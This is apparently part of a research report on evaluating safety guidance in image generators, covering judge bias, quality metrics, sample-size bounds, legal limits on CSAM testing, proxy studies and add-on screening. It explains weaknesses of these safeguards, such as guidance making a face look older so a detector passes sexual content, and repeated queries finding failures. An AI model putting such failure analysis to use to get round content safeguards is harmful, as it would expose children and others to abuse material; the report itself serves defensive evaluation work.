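a = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

The labels have to come from the model under test, since the judge may make different mistakes on another model's output.

### How the judge changes the verdict

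Kil and colleagues had Qwen3-VL sort their pictures into four categories, and they also ran NudeNet on the same prompt collections. The table shows their results on Ring-A-Bell. RECE edits the model's weights, and ASCG, their own guidance method, acts only where its classifier detects nudity.

| Method | Safe | Partly nude | Fully explicit | Irrelevant to the prompt | Flagged by NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
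| None | 11.4% | 10.1% | 74.7% | 3.8% | 68.4% |
| RECE | 51.9% | 2.5% | 0% | 45.6% | 11.4% |
| SAFREE | 58.2% | 19.0% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| ASCG | 39.2% | 44.3% | 8.9% | 7.6% | 69.6% |

Each of the three methods does best on a different measure. RECE produced no fully explicit pictures, but 46% of its pictures were unrelated to the prompt. ASCG had the highest share of pictures that were relevant and not fully explicit, at 83.5%. NudeNet flagged SAFREE's pictures least often, and it flagged slightly more of ASCG's pictures than of the unguided model's.

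Kil and colleagues point out that researchers usually use only harmless captions to check whether pictures match their prompts. A method can therefore score well on both this test and the safety test if it keeps its quality on harmless captions but produces noise for risky prompts, because a nudity detector passes noise. Adding an "irrelevant" category to the safety test reveals this failure.

NudeNet also seems to miss explicit pictures. Of the 79 pictures made with SAFREE, it flagged seven, while Qwen3-VL rated ten as fully explicit. If Qwen3-VL is right, NudeNet missed at least three of them. But Kil and colleagues support their choice of Qwen3-VL as judge mainly with example pictures, and a general-purpose model like this can be wrong too.

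*Decoupled Safety Control* also tested SAFREE on the same version of Stable Diffusion and on collections with the same names, but reported much higher figures.

| Collection | Fully explicit, Qwen3-VL, ASCG paper | Flagged by NudeNet, ASCG paper | Flagged by NudeNet, DSC paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 12.7% | 8.9% | 27.8% |
| UnlearnDiff | 2.1% | 14.1% | 35.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 20.2% | 34.8% | 60.1% |

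The choice of judge explains only part of the gap, since the NudeNet figures also differ by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. The unguided model also did worse in the DSC paper, scoring 80.9% on UnlearnDiff against 64.1% in Kil and colleagues' paper. The DSC paper used 116 UnlearnDiff prompts, while Kil and colleagues' percentages are consistent with 142. The samplers also differed, and the DSC paper counted a picture as a failure when NudeNet gave nudity a probability above 0.6. Neither paper shows how much each difference matters, so SAFREE can be reliably compared only with other methods in the same table.

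The two papers' FID scores for SAFREE, 9.0 and 25.3, measure different things. Kil and colleagues compared SAFREE's pictures with the unguided model's, so 9.0 measures how much SAFREE changed them. The DSC paper compared SAFREE's pictures with real photographs. The unguided model scored 25.0 on that test, so SAFREE's pictures were hardly any further from photographs than the unguided model's.

*Decoupled Safety Control* also had four automatic judges and five human annotators rate the same MMA-Diffusion pictures. The table gives the share rated unsafe when Safety-Guided Flow (SGF) or DSC was added to Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) or SAFREE.

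| Judge | SLD with SGF | SLD with DSC | SAFREE with SGF | SAFREE with DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| Human annotators | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

DSC scores better with all five judges, so that conclusion is fairly reliable, but the size of the improvement varies between judges. With Safe Latent Diffusion, replacing SGF with DSC cut unsafe pictures by 43% by NudeNet's count and by 65% by the annotators' count. If the annotators were right, NudeNet's total was a third too low for SGF and a tenth too high for DSC. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this problem, in which a judge's errors depend on the method under test.

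The 95% confidence interval for NudeNet's 29.7% runs from 26.9% to 32.6%, far below the annotators' 44.1%, because it accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for the detector's mistakes. Automatic judging can also make an improvement look larger than it is. On CoPro, the benchmark with seven kinds of harm, adding DSC to SAFREE lowered the average score by 42% as measured by the usual classifier but by only 18% as measured by human annotators.

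### Why the guiding classifier must not be the judge

The classifier that guided the generator is the worst choice of judge, because guidance removes the harmful content it recognises and leaves mostly harm that it misses. In the earlier four-mode example, recognised harm made up 8% of the unguided output and unrecognised harm 2%. If the same classifier then judges the results and flags everything scoring below 0.5, it gives the following results.

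| Guidance strength | True share of harmful output | Share that the guiding classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% |
| w = 1 | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| w = 5 | 2.2% | almost 0 |
| w = 20 | 1.2% | almost 0 |

Without guidance, the classifier detects 80% of the harm, which many testers would consider acceptable. At w = 1 it detects about 17%, and at w = 5 almost none. Validating the classifier only on the unguided model's pictures would not have revealed this drop.

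A second classifier is a better judge only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its developers trained it on the same pictures, or on labels from the first classifier, it will probably miss the same harmful content. People should therefore also look at a random sample of the outputs that every automatic judge has passed.

Tuning can cause a milder form of the same problem. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest score has partly fitted the safeguard to the judge and prompts used for scoring. DSC's developers chose its settings on prompts outside the test collections, so the safeguard wasn't fitted to the test prompts, though it may still have been fitted to the judge.

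The rule applies to harmless losses too, for instance when CLIP both guides the pictures and scores how well they match their captions.

### Measuring the loss of harmless content

To compute FID, a program first passes each picture through an image-recognition network, which turns it into a long list of numbers. It then compares the averages m and the covariances C of two sets of pictures:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

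Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the list contained only one number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. FID therefore can't distinguish blur or odd colours from a loss of variety.

The FID formula doesn't use the prompts. If a thousand pictures were shuffled among a thousand captions, nearly every picture would have the wrong caption, but FID would stay the same.

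FID also depends on the number of pictures. For SAFREE with DSC, it was 21.0 on the first 10,000 captions of a set and 17.1 on all 30,000. That 3.9-point difference is nearly as large as the 4.3 points by which DSC had improved SAFREE's score. The number of pictures may be one reason *SAFREE*, which used 1,000, reports a distance of 36.4 from the unguided model, while Kil and colleagues report 9.0.

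CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's list of numbers for the picture and its list for the prompt, usually multiplied by 100. A picture with the right subject and setting gets most of the possible score, even if the details are wrong. In an example from Yousaf and colleagues, a picture with the wrong number and colours of vases scored higher than a correct one.

TIFA checks the details one by one. Its 4,081 prompts come with 25,829 automatically written questions, about six for each prompt. For a prompt about three golden retrievers, suitable questions would be "How many dogs are there?" and "What breed are they?" The generator makes one picture per prompt, a vision-language model answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

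Yousaf and colleagues used TIFA to retest safeguards that had seemed almost free of side effects. One of them, DES, fine-tunes the text encoder so that unsafe prompts produce the embeddings of safe ones. It improved FID from 17.2 to 16.2 and lowered CLIPScore only from 26.5 to 25.5, but TIFA fell from 76.3 to 71.6. Accuracy fell unevenly, from 84.1% to 71.1% on questions about food but only from 52.9% to 51.7% on spatial relations. The average CLIPScore of DES's pictures was about the same in every category, so it did not show the problem with food.

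Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the prompt embeddings, which moved closer together during fine-tuning. For each model they measured the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. Under DES it was 80% of the original value overall and 68% for food. Categories whose embeddings moved closer together also lost more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.86. A correlation across eleven categories doesn't prove that this contraction caused the loss, but a change to the training supports that explanation. When they added penalties to DES's training that preserved the distances between prompts, TIFA recovered to 75.4, and the average attack success rate rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

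Most of the methods in that study change the text encoder or other weights, so the result may not apply to guidance. The one guidance method tested, Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting, scored 73.9, a loss of 2.4 points. *SAFREE* reports a similar loss of 2.1 points for the same setting, although its scores are higher throughout. Shrinking embeddings can't explain these losses, because Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't change the text encoder.

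A second benchmark, GenEval, shows where some of the loss occurs. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the share of correct pictures for two-object prompts fell from 34.9% to 25.8%, while counting improved slightly. These tests all cover negative guidance or prompt editing. Guidance with a separate classifier should be tested the same way. For ASCG, Kil and colleagues report FID and CLIPScore on ordinary captions, and neither would reveal missing details of this kind.

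TIFA also has gaps. The model that answers the questions can make mistakes, and the questions cover only what the prompt mentions. If a safeguard turns most of the women in pictures of "a swimmer" into men, every answer can still be correct. With only one picture per prompt, the test also can't detect whether pictures generated from the same prompt have become alike.

Measures of diversity fill part of this gap. A common one is the average distance, computed for instance with LPIPS, between every pair of pictures generated from the same prompt. A fall in this average indicates that the pictures have become less varied. Random damage can hide that loss, though, because different coloured blotches increase the measured distance between pictures.

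The average distance between pictures also barely changes when a safeguard removes a whole mode. Suppose a prompt has ten equally common modes, with a distance of 1 between pictures from different modes and 0 within a mode. The average distance is 0.90. If the safeguard removes one mode, the average becomes 0.89. To find this loss, a tester has to label the pictures and count each group with and without the safeguard.

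Such counts need large samples. A tester needs about 2,400 pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of women from 50% to 46% at the usual 5% significance level.

### How many clean samples are enough

A test that finds no harmful output doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

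r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean samples, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean samples. RECE's zero on Ring-A-Bell is much weaker evidence because it comes from only 79 pictures, so the true rate of fully explicit output on such prompts could be up to 3.7%.

Small samples also make rankings unreliable. On the same prompts, the 95% interval is about 4% to 17% for ASCG's 8.9% and 7% to 22% for SAFREE's 12.7%, so their order could easily be due to chance.

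The bound assumes that the judge detects every harmful output. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit after 1,000 samples without a flag is 0.37% instead of 0.3%. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, even three million samples without a flag provide no evidence about how common that kind is. The bound also holds only for prompts like those in the test. If 1,000 samples are spread evenly over ten kinds of harm, there are only 100 for each.

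The same formula gives the number of queries until a likely failure. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, use this number to measure how much protection a safeguard offers. With a failure rate of r per query, the chance of at least one failure in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The number needed to reach a probability α is the smallest whole number n for which

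n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r)

In the four-mode example, 2.2% of the output at w = 5 was harmful content that the classifier missed. For α = 95%, the formula gives 134.7, so 135 queries are enough for a 95% chance of at least one harmful output. Without guidance, 10% of the output was harmful, and 29 queries would have been enough. Guidance removed more than three quarters of the harm, but a persistent user needs less than five times as many attempts.

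Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose a period, such as 20 years, during which a determined user should be unlikely to succeed. At ten seconds per attempt, a user could make about 63 million attempts in 20 years. To keep the chance of any success below 5%, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 1.2 billion, and testing that directly would take about 3.7 billion samples without a failure. No ordinary benchmark is nearly that large, so a developer can't get such a guarantee from sampling alone. Limits on repeated attempts help by reducing the number of attempts, not the failure rate.

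Real queries are not fully independent, since one prompt may fail every time and another never. The formula therefore works best for a user who draws fresh prompts from the same mixture as the test. A user who learns from each attempt may need far fewer attempts.

### When most alarms are false

Test collections usually contain a large share of harmful prompts, whereas a public service receives mostly harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly flags 0.95 on average and wrongly flags about 1,000, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

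On a test set in which half the requests are harmful, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The difference comes only from the mix of requests. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of the service's requests correctly.

Catching more harmful requests would barely increase the proportion of flags that are right. Even if the detector caught every one, only one flag in 1,001 would be right. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% raises the proportion to about one in 106. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000. A second detector with the same error rates, applied only to requests the first has flagged, would bring the proportion to one in 12 if its mistakes were independent of the first's. But both are likely to wrongly flag the same swimwear and classical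 nudes, so the gain will be smaller.

If a gate that switches guidance on had the same error rates, it would alter about a thousand harmless pictures for every harmful one it caught. A service can tolerate more false alarms from such a gate than from a detector that triggers penalties, because a wrongly opened gate may only make a small change to a picture, such as lengthening a sleeve, while a wrong flag can lead to someone losing their account.

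## Sexual content involving minors: testing what may not be generated

Testers usually measure a safeguard by trying to produce harmful output and counting how often they succeed. With child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a successful attempt would create illegal images, so almost nobody is legally allowed to run such a test. Developers therefore have less evidence about how well guidance blocks CSAM than about how well it blocks other harmful content, although failing to block CSAM does the most damage.

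AI-generated images can harm real children even when no camera recorded any abuse. According to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders make images of children they know and of past victims, and use AI imagery for grooming and blackmail. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, as implied by the factsheet's percentage increase. The volume of AI-generated material also slows investigators, who have to search through it for children in real danger.

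### Who may hold, train on or generate it

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much AI safety research assumes access to data that the law, for good reasons, denies researchers. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and at Thorn, which develops technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Their overview mainly reflects the situation in the United States.

| | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
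|---|---|---|---|---|
| May access CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| May access its hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May train a model on it | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| May generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

Developers use hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images, to find CSAM in their training data, but a newly generated picture has no hash on any list. In some cases a developer may also extract image embeddings from CSAM detected on its own platform. Anything more requires a partnership with a hotline or the police. Hotlines can give outside developers limited, secure access for building detectors, but hotlines are not allowed to test generators. The police are allowed to, though Kale and colleagues warn that they may lack the money or expertise.

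These limits affect almost every kind of guidance. A developer can use embeddings of finished images to train a classifier for finished images, but a classifier for partly generated images is normally trained on images with noise added, and the developer has no images to add noise to. Methods that steer away from unsafe reference images need those images. Negative guidance needs only a description, but the developer still has to choose its settings, usually by counting the harmful images that remain.

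Detectors are also hard to compare because there is no public benchmark for CSAM. People who label or review the material risk trauma, which is a reason to keep their number small even where the law would allow more.

Kale and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that child safety requires applying existing methods more consistently, not developing new ones. That view is partly right, since hash matching and limits on what a service will generate need no new research. But developers cannot apply a test more consistently if it produces illegal images.

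### Two concepts learned apart

Removing every abuse image from the training data would not be enough, because a generator can combine things it learned separately, which Kale and colleagues call concept fusion. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine the two.

They demonstrated the effect with harmless features from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They trained diffusion models on pictures of people with blond hair and pictures of people wearing eyeglasses, but none showing both. The models could still generate blond people wearing glasses, but only when there was enough training data, so there seems to be a threshold below which a model can't combine two concepts. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for a large commercial model, or whether removing 99.9% of the relevant pictures would be enough to get below it.

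The combination of blond hair and eyeglasses is a proxy concept, a harmless and legal stand-in with the same structure as the prohibited content. The demonstration shows that a model can fuse two concepts without any example that combines them. It can't show how often this would happen with other concepts, because glasses cover a small part of the face, while nudity changes the appearance of the whole body.

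Fusion also suggests a way to build a safety score without any illegal examples. A developer could train one detector on ordinary pictures of children and adults and another on lawful adult material, then multiply their outputs. If c is the probability that a picture shows a child and e the probability that it is sexual, and the two judgements are independent, the safety score is

s = 1 − c · e

The product of the two detectors' scores is high only if both detectors work. If one recognises 94% of children and the other 95% of sexual content, and their errors are independent, together they recognise only 89% of the pictures that contain both. The true figure could be lower, because neither detector was trained on the combination.

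### What the law allows a tester to do

Deliberately generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even to test a safeguard. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test proxy concepts instead or avoid such testing.

The Seventh Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) does not change this. On August 25, the federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home. The government had conceded that the images showed no actual child. The judges relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home and a 2002 one that rejected similar arguments for banning virtual images. A 1990 decision still allows the government to punish home possession of material showing real children.

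The ruling covers the law only as applied to this defendant, who still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. A company that generated such images as a test would be producing them, so the ruling offers it no protection. The judges expressed concern about the limit set by the older decisions, but said only the Supreme Court could change it. One of them wrote separately that the courts would benefit from further guidance, as Mealey's reported in *7th Circuit* (2026).

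In the United Kingdom, making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law blocked companies from testing their models or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they could not check whether a safeguard worked. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this by giving authorised testers a defence. The defence covers tests of whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and tests of whether a technology could be used to create it. Tests of a general-purpose generator with guidance would fall into the second category.

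Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but a company that started testing relying on the Act alone would still be breaking the law. The section lets a minister create the defence through regulations, which Parliament has to approve. The minister must then authorise each tester, and can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation.

The same Act criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to create CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. This offence was not yet in force as of August 2026. The UK government says it is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers in general.

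The European Union has gone further in placing duties on developers. Since December 2, 2026, an amendment to its AI Act has banned systems intended to generate CSAM. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, the ban also covers a general-purpose system if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. Intentionally using any AI system to create CSAM is also banned.

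Because of the word "adequate", a provider that relies on guidance may be legally required to show that it works, but the most direct evidence would come from generating the prohibited output. National law can allow certain authorised tests through a limited defence for people acting with a legal right, so the tests a provider may run could differ between member states. In member states without this defence, the evidence will have to come from proxy concepts and from tests of the detectors.

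### The "child wearing glasses" study

Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations. In the most thorough proxy study, Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children would work. They used "child wearing glasses" as the proxy, with glasses in place of sexual content. They chose glasses partly because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child.

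The filter first has to identify which pictures show children. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detection methods, from keyword lists to age estimators and vision-language models, on two collections of captioned pictures. They counted anyone under 18 as a child, including drawn figures and people only partly shown. The table lists the method that found the most children using each kind of information.

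| Collection | Information used | Pictures of children detected | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Raising detection by the last few points produced many false positives. On CC3M, adding the caption found about 100 more pictures of children in the test sample but wrongly flagged about 2,000 more pictures without children, or roughly 20 for each additional picture of a child. Even the best method missed 6% of the pictures of children. If 7% of a billion training images showed children, that miss rate would leave more than four million of those pictures in the data, and a detection rate of 99.9% would still leave 70,000.

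Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on each collection, with and without the filter, keeping everything else the same. The filter removed about 27% of the pictures in each collection but still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in the much larger LAION-Face. In LAION-Face, the method they could feasibly run found only 87% of the pictures of children.

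Human raters judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses. With straightforward prompts, the filtered models needed 12 (CC3M) and 9 (LAION-Face) attempts for a 95% chance of at least one such picture, only a few more than the unfiltered models. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24% per picture, and nine to 28% to 31%. These rates are generous because a picture counted if the rater was even slightly confident that it showed a child with glasses.

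Filtering did make the children in the surviving pictures look older. Raters judged them to be about 15 on average, instead of 7 or 8. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering offers limited protection for models that stay on a company's servers and none for models with published weights.

### What happened to playgrounds and mothers

In the same study, Creţu and colleagues looked for damage to harmless concepts that often appear alongside children. They generated 50 pictures per model for each of the prompts "playground", "woman" and "mother".

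Playgrounds became harder to generate with the LAION-Face model but not with the CC3M model. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a human face, and faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed nearly all of the dataset's playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so enough empty playgrounds may have remained for the model to learn from.

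Women did not become harder to generate, and mothers sometimes became easier, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers were simpler. Mothers looked older with both collections, and with LAION-Face both women and mothers more often appeared as paintings or other stylised figures. According to the study's summary, young women were difficult to generate, but the detailed results support a narrower conclusion, that the models still produced women but made mothers look older.

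A standard measure of overall image quality detected almost none of this. It changed by a statistically significant amount in only two cases, and even a significant change wouldn't have shown which concept was at fault.

Creţu and colleagues also tried filters with fewer false alarms, which found slightly fewer children. These filters avoided some of the original side effects but introduced others. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women were no longer more stylised. With CC3M, the new filter made playgrounds rarer and mothers more stylised, which the original filter had not done.

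### What carries over to guidance

The study tested data filtering, so the number of attempts and the size of the age shift don't show how a guided model would perform. The detection results are more relevant, because a classifier that guides generation also has to recognise children. Recognition is harder during generation, since the classifier works on noisy images or blurred estimates and usually can't rely on a caption written for the finished picture.

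Guidance has one potential advantage over data filtering, which has to remove all pictures of children from the training data to stop a model from combining children with sexual content. Guidance can target only sexual pictures of children. If its classifier can tell these from benign ones, the model should still be able to generate pictures of playgrounds and mothers.

The glasses proxy could test this directly. A developer would guide an ordinary model away from children wearing glasses and count the generated images of four groups before and after: children with and without glasses, and adults with and without glasses. If images of children with glasses still appeared, the exclusion would be incomplete. If images of any other group became less common, the guidance would be suppressing too much. To imitate the real restrictions, the developer would have to train the classifier without any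 pictures of children wearing glasses.

This test would show whether a classifier built from separate parts can recognise a combination it has never seen. A good result would not establish a failure rate for CSAM, because the two detectors might work better on glasses than on sexual content, and the generator might combine the real concepts more or less readily than the test concepts. A bad result would be more informative, because there would be little reason to trust a method on CSAM if it failed on something as distinct as glasses.

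### Ages close to 18

Most detectors easily identify a toddler as a minor. They are least reliable for teenagers and young adults, where a year or two separates illegal from lawful content and a face indicates age only roughly. A generated person also has no date of birth to check.

Suppose an age estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If it treats everyone with an estimated age of 18 or more as an adult, it will misclassify 37% of 17-year-olds. Raising the cutoff to 25 reduces this to 0.4%, but then 95% of 20-year-olds, half of 25-year-olds and 5% of 30-year-olds are treated as children. The numbers are invented, but any estimator with errors of this size has the same trade-off.

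Real tests may make detectors look better than they are near the boundary. Creţu and colleagues left out of their CC3M test sample the 63 pictures, out of 10,000, that human annotators disagreed about. This is reasonable because a benchmark needs reliable labels, but it removes some of the hardest cases. The rates in the table also average over children of every age. If data filtering makes the remaining children look about 15, they will be closer to the ages that a detector is most likely to get wrong.

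Errors about age can also make the ranking that guidance depends on wrong. The next table shows the combined score s = 1 − c · e for invented probabilities. The last column is the factor by which guidance at w = 5 multiplies each picture's weight before rescaling.

| Picture | Probability of a child, c | Probability of sexual content, e | Safety score | Factor at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family at the beach | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
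| Paediatric illustration | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Prohibited, age recognised | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| Prohibited, person taken for an adult | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The prohibited picture with the misjudged age keeps five times as much of its weight as the medical illustration. Stronger guidance increases this difference because the harmful picture has the higher score.

The gradient has a further problem. Differentiating the logarithm of the combined score gives

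∇ log s = − (e · ∇c + c · ∇e) / (1 − c · e)

For the picture with the misjudged age, the term that makes the person look older has a weight of 0.99, and the term that makes the picture less sexual has a weight of 0.30. If both detectors respond equally strongly to changes in the pixels, guidance mostly makes the person's face look a few years older. The classifier then accepts a picture that is just as sexual and still close to the boundary. A safer design would drop the age term and reduce only the sexual content whenever the person could realistically be under 18.

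### Checking add-ons without generating pictures

Much of the risk with published models comes from LoRA adaptors, small add-on files that specialise a general image model for one kind of content. Model-sharing websites need to know whether an add-on is meant for CSAM, but they can't find out by running it. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed Gaussian probing, a way to look for signs of specialisation inside the model.

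The program attaches the add-on to its base model, feeds in random noise without a prompt and runs the usual denoising steps. It records the numbers that appear in chosen layers inside the network but never turns the result into a picture. Then it averages these internal numbers, H, over T steps and m different samples of noise:

Φ = (1 / mT) · Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(noiseⱼ)

The result, Φ, compactly describes how the add-on changes the model's internal response. A simple classifier, trained on the descriptions of add-ons with known purposes, then sorts new add-ons.

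Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained about 2,000 add-ons for three families of image model, half on harmless pictures and half on adult pornography. They compared probing with a classifier that read the add-ons' weights directly. The classifier was sometimes better at separating harmless from pornographic add-ons, but it could also distinguish which of two harmless collections an add-on had been trained on. Probing mostly could not do this for two of the three families, which suggests that it responds more to content than to accidental features of the training data. This matters because an uploader can change superficial features without changing what the add-on does.

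For the real application, the researchers accessed CSAM-specialised add-ons through authorised organisations, without handling any of the underlying images. Probing identified all 18 add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX. Because these samples are small, the true miss rates could be as high as 15%, 8% and 4% respectively, at 95% confidence and assuming that future add-ons resemble those tested. Probing wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless add-ons for the first two models and 4.2% for FLUX.

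One platform reports hundreds of thousands of new add-ons in a single month, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many wrong flags. The platform couldn't settle doubtful cases by generating a picture. It would have to look at other evidence, such as the uploader's description, or pass the case to an authorised body. Screening uploads this way is still considerably better than waiting for users to report them.

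However, Gaussian probing can't supply the missing failure rate of a guided model. It gives a yes-or-no result on whether somebody trained an add-on directly on a category of content. The failure rate is the share of harmful outputs for a given mixture of prompts, and concept fusion can raise it above zero even in a model with no specialisation. Suriyakumar and colleagues explicitly leave out harmful abilities that arise from combining or merging add-ons.

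Guidance also leaves the weights unchanged, so the ordinary probe gives the same result whether or not a service uses guidance. A developer could run the probe with guidance switched on, but converting the result into a failure rate would require guided models with known failure rates. Measuring those rates would mean generating the prohibited images.

### How much harmless content to give up

The argument for accepting heavy over-suppression is that the two errors do unequal harm. A user who can't generate a picture of a birthday party is inconvenienced and can take a photograph instead, whereas a sexual image of a recognisable child can harm that child for years. Since nobody can directly measure how often a model still generates such images, it is reasonable to suppress too much rather than too little.

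Caution does not justify suppressing everything, though. Suppose that one harmful picture is as bad as the loss of L harmless ones. Blocking a group of pictures, of which a share p is harmful, is then worthwhile if

p · L > 1 − p

With L at one million, this condition holds whenever more than about one picture in a million is harmful. Suppose one in a thousand sexual pictures of people who look about 20 shows somebody who could pass for a minor. A service should then block them all, although the other 999 are lawful. But if a request for a playground produces a prohibited image once in a billion times, blocking playgrounds is not worthwhile even with L this high.

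A developer willing to lose any number of harmless images would have to remove at least one of the two concepts completely. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed all people from its training data and then could not get it to generate any person. That prevented direct misuse, but few users would want such a generator. Excluding all sexual content is less drastic and in principle makes age estimation unnecessary, but it loses lawful adult art and some sexual-health material, and filters also miss some sexual content.

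Suppressing depictions of children would also affect people with good reasons to make them. Kale and colleagues cite children's medical images as a case where harmful and legitimate content are hard to separate. A paediatrician may need to show a rash or explain an examination. Abuse-prevention organisations need pictures that teach children about their bodies and whom to tell about abuse, and a classifier may react to the same features that make these pictures useful. Parents who want to retouch a holiday photograph are a much larger group. For medical work, a separate service with verified users and human oversight seems better than lowering the standard for everyone.

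Over-suppression can also prevent only some misuse. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material comes from models with published weights, whose users can leave guidance out. Stricter guidance on a hosted service may prevent misuse there, but it does not affect those models. Kale and colleagues consider it critical for adoption to measure and reduce the loss of usefulness that safeguards cause. They also take seriously the objection that too much attention to technical safeguards could draw effort away from education, victim support and law enforcement.

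On balance, the evidence supports suppressing sexual content very broadly whenever a person might be a minor, with a wide margin above 18, and treating non-sexual pictures of children much more lightly. A fixed rule suits the suppression of sexual content better than stronger guidance, which would eliminate the paediatric illustration long before it made a high-scoring prohibited picture rare. A service can refuse the request or discard the finished picture, and use guidance as an additional layer.

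The loss of benign content is easy to test, because a developer may generate any number of images of playgrounds, mothers with babies and vaccination clinics. Comparing such images with and without the safeguard would show how much is lost, even while the rate at which sexual content involving minors gets through remains unknown.

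## Targeted disinformation: harm that the text alone may not show

Targeted disinformation is a false or misleading claim that is intended to deceive and worded for a chosen audience. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines it as disinformation that appeals to the concerns and emotions of a specific group. Misinformation is a wider term that also covers falsehoods people pass on in good faith.

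No published study appears to have tested classifier guidance against targeted disinformation. Audits of chatbots, tests of refusals and experiments on persuasion offer some evidence, but they can only partly replace a direct test.

### Four messages about a mayor

Suppose a Mayor Harlow plans to end free swimming for pensioners but will keep their free bus passes. An opponent who knows this sends pensioners a false message about the passes. The table compares that message with three harmless texts that use almost the same words.

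| Message | Kind | False claim | Intent to deceive | Fitted to pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mayor Harlow will scrap free bus passes for pensioners." | Disinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It is false that Mayor Harlow will scrap free bus passes for pensioners." | Fact-check | No | No | No |
| "Mayor Harlow will scrap free bus passes for pensioners and issue pogo sticks." | Satire | Not meant literally | No | No |
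| "Mayor Harlow will scrap free swimming for pensioners." | Campaigning | No | No | Yes |

A classifier that reacts to political subjects and persuasive wording would give all four messages similar scores, so guidance would make them all rarer by about the same factor. A better classifier could detect quotation and jokes, and score the fact-check and the satire as safer. But it would need information about the mayor's plans to distinguish the disinformation from the campaign message.

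Even that knowledge wouldn't reveal intent. If a worried pensioner believes the rumour and repeats it word for word, a classifier that reads only the text must give it the same score as the original. A developer can avoid this problem by trying to exclude false claims whatever the motive, but then the safeguard also has to deal with honest mistakes.

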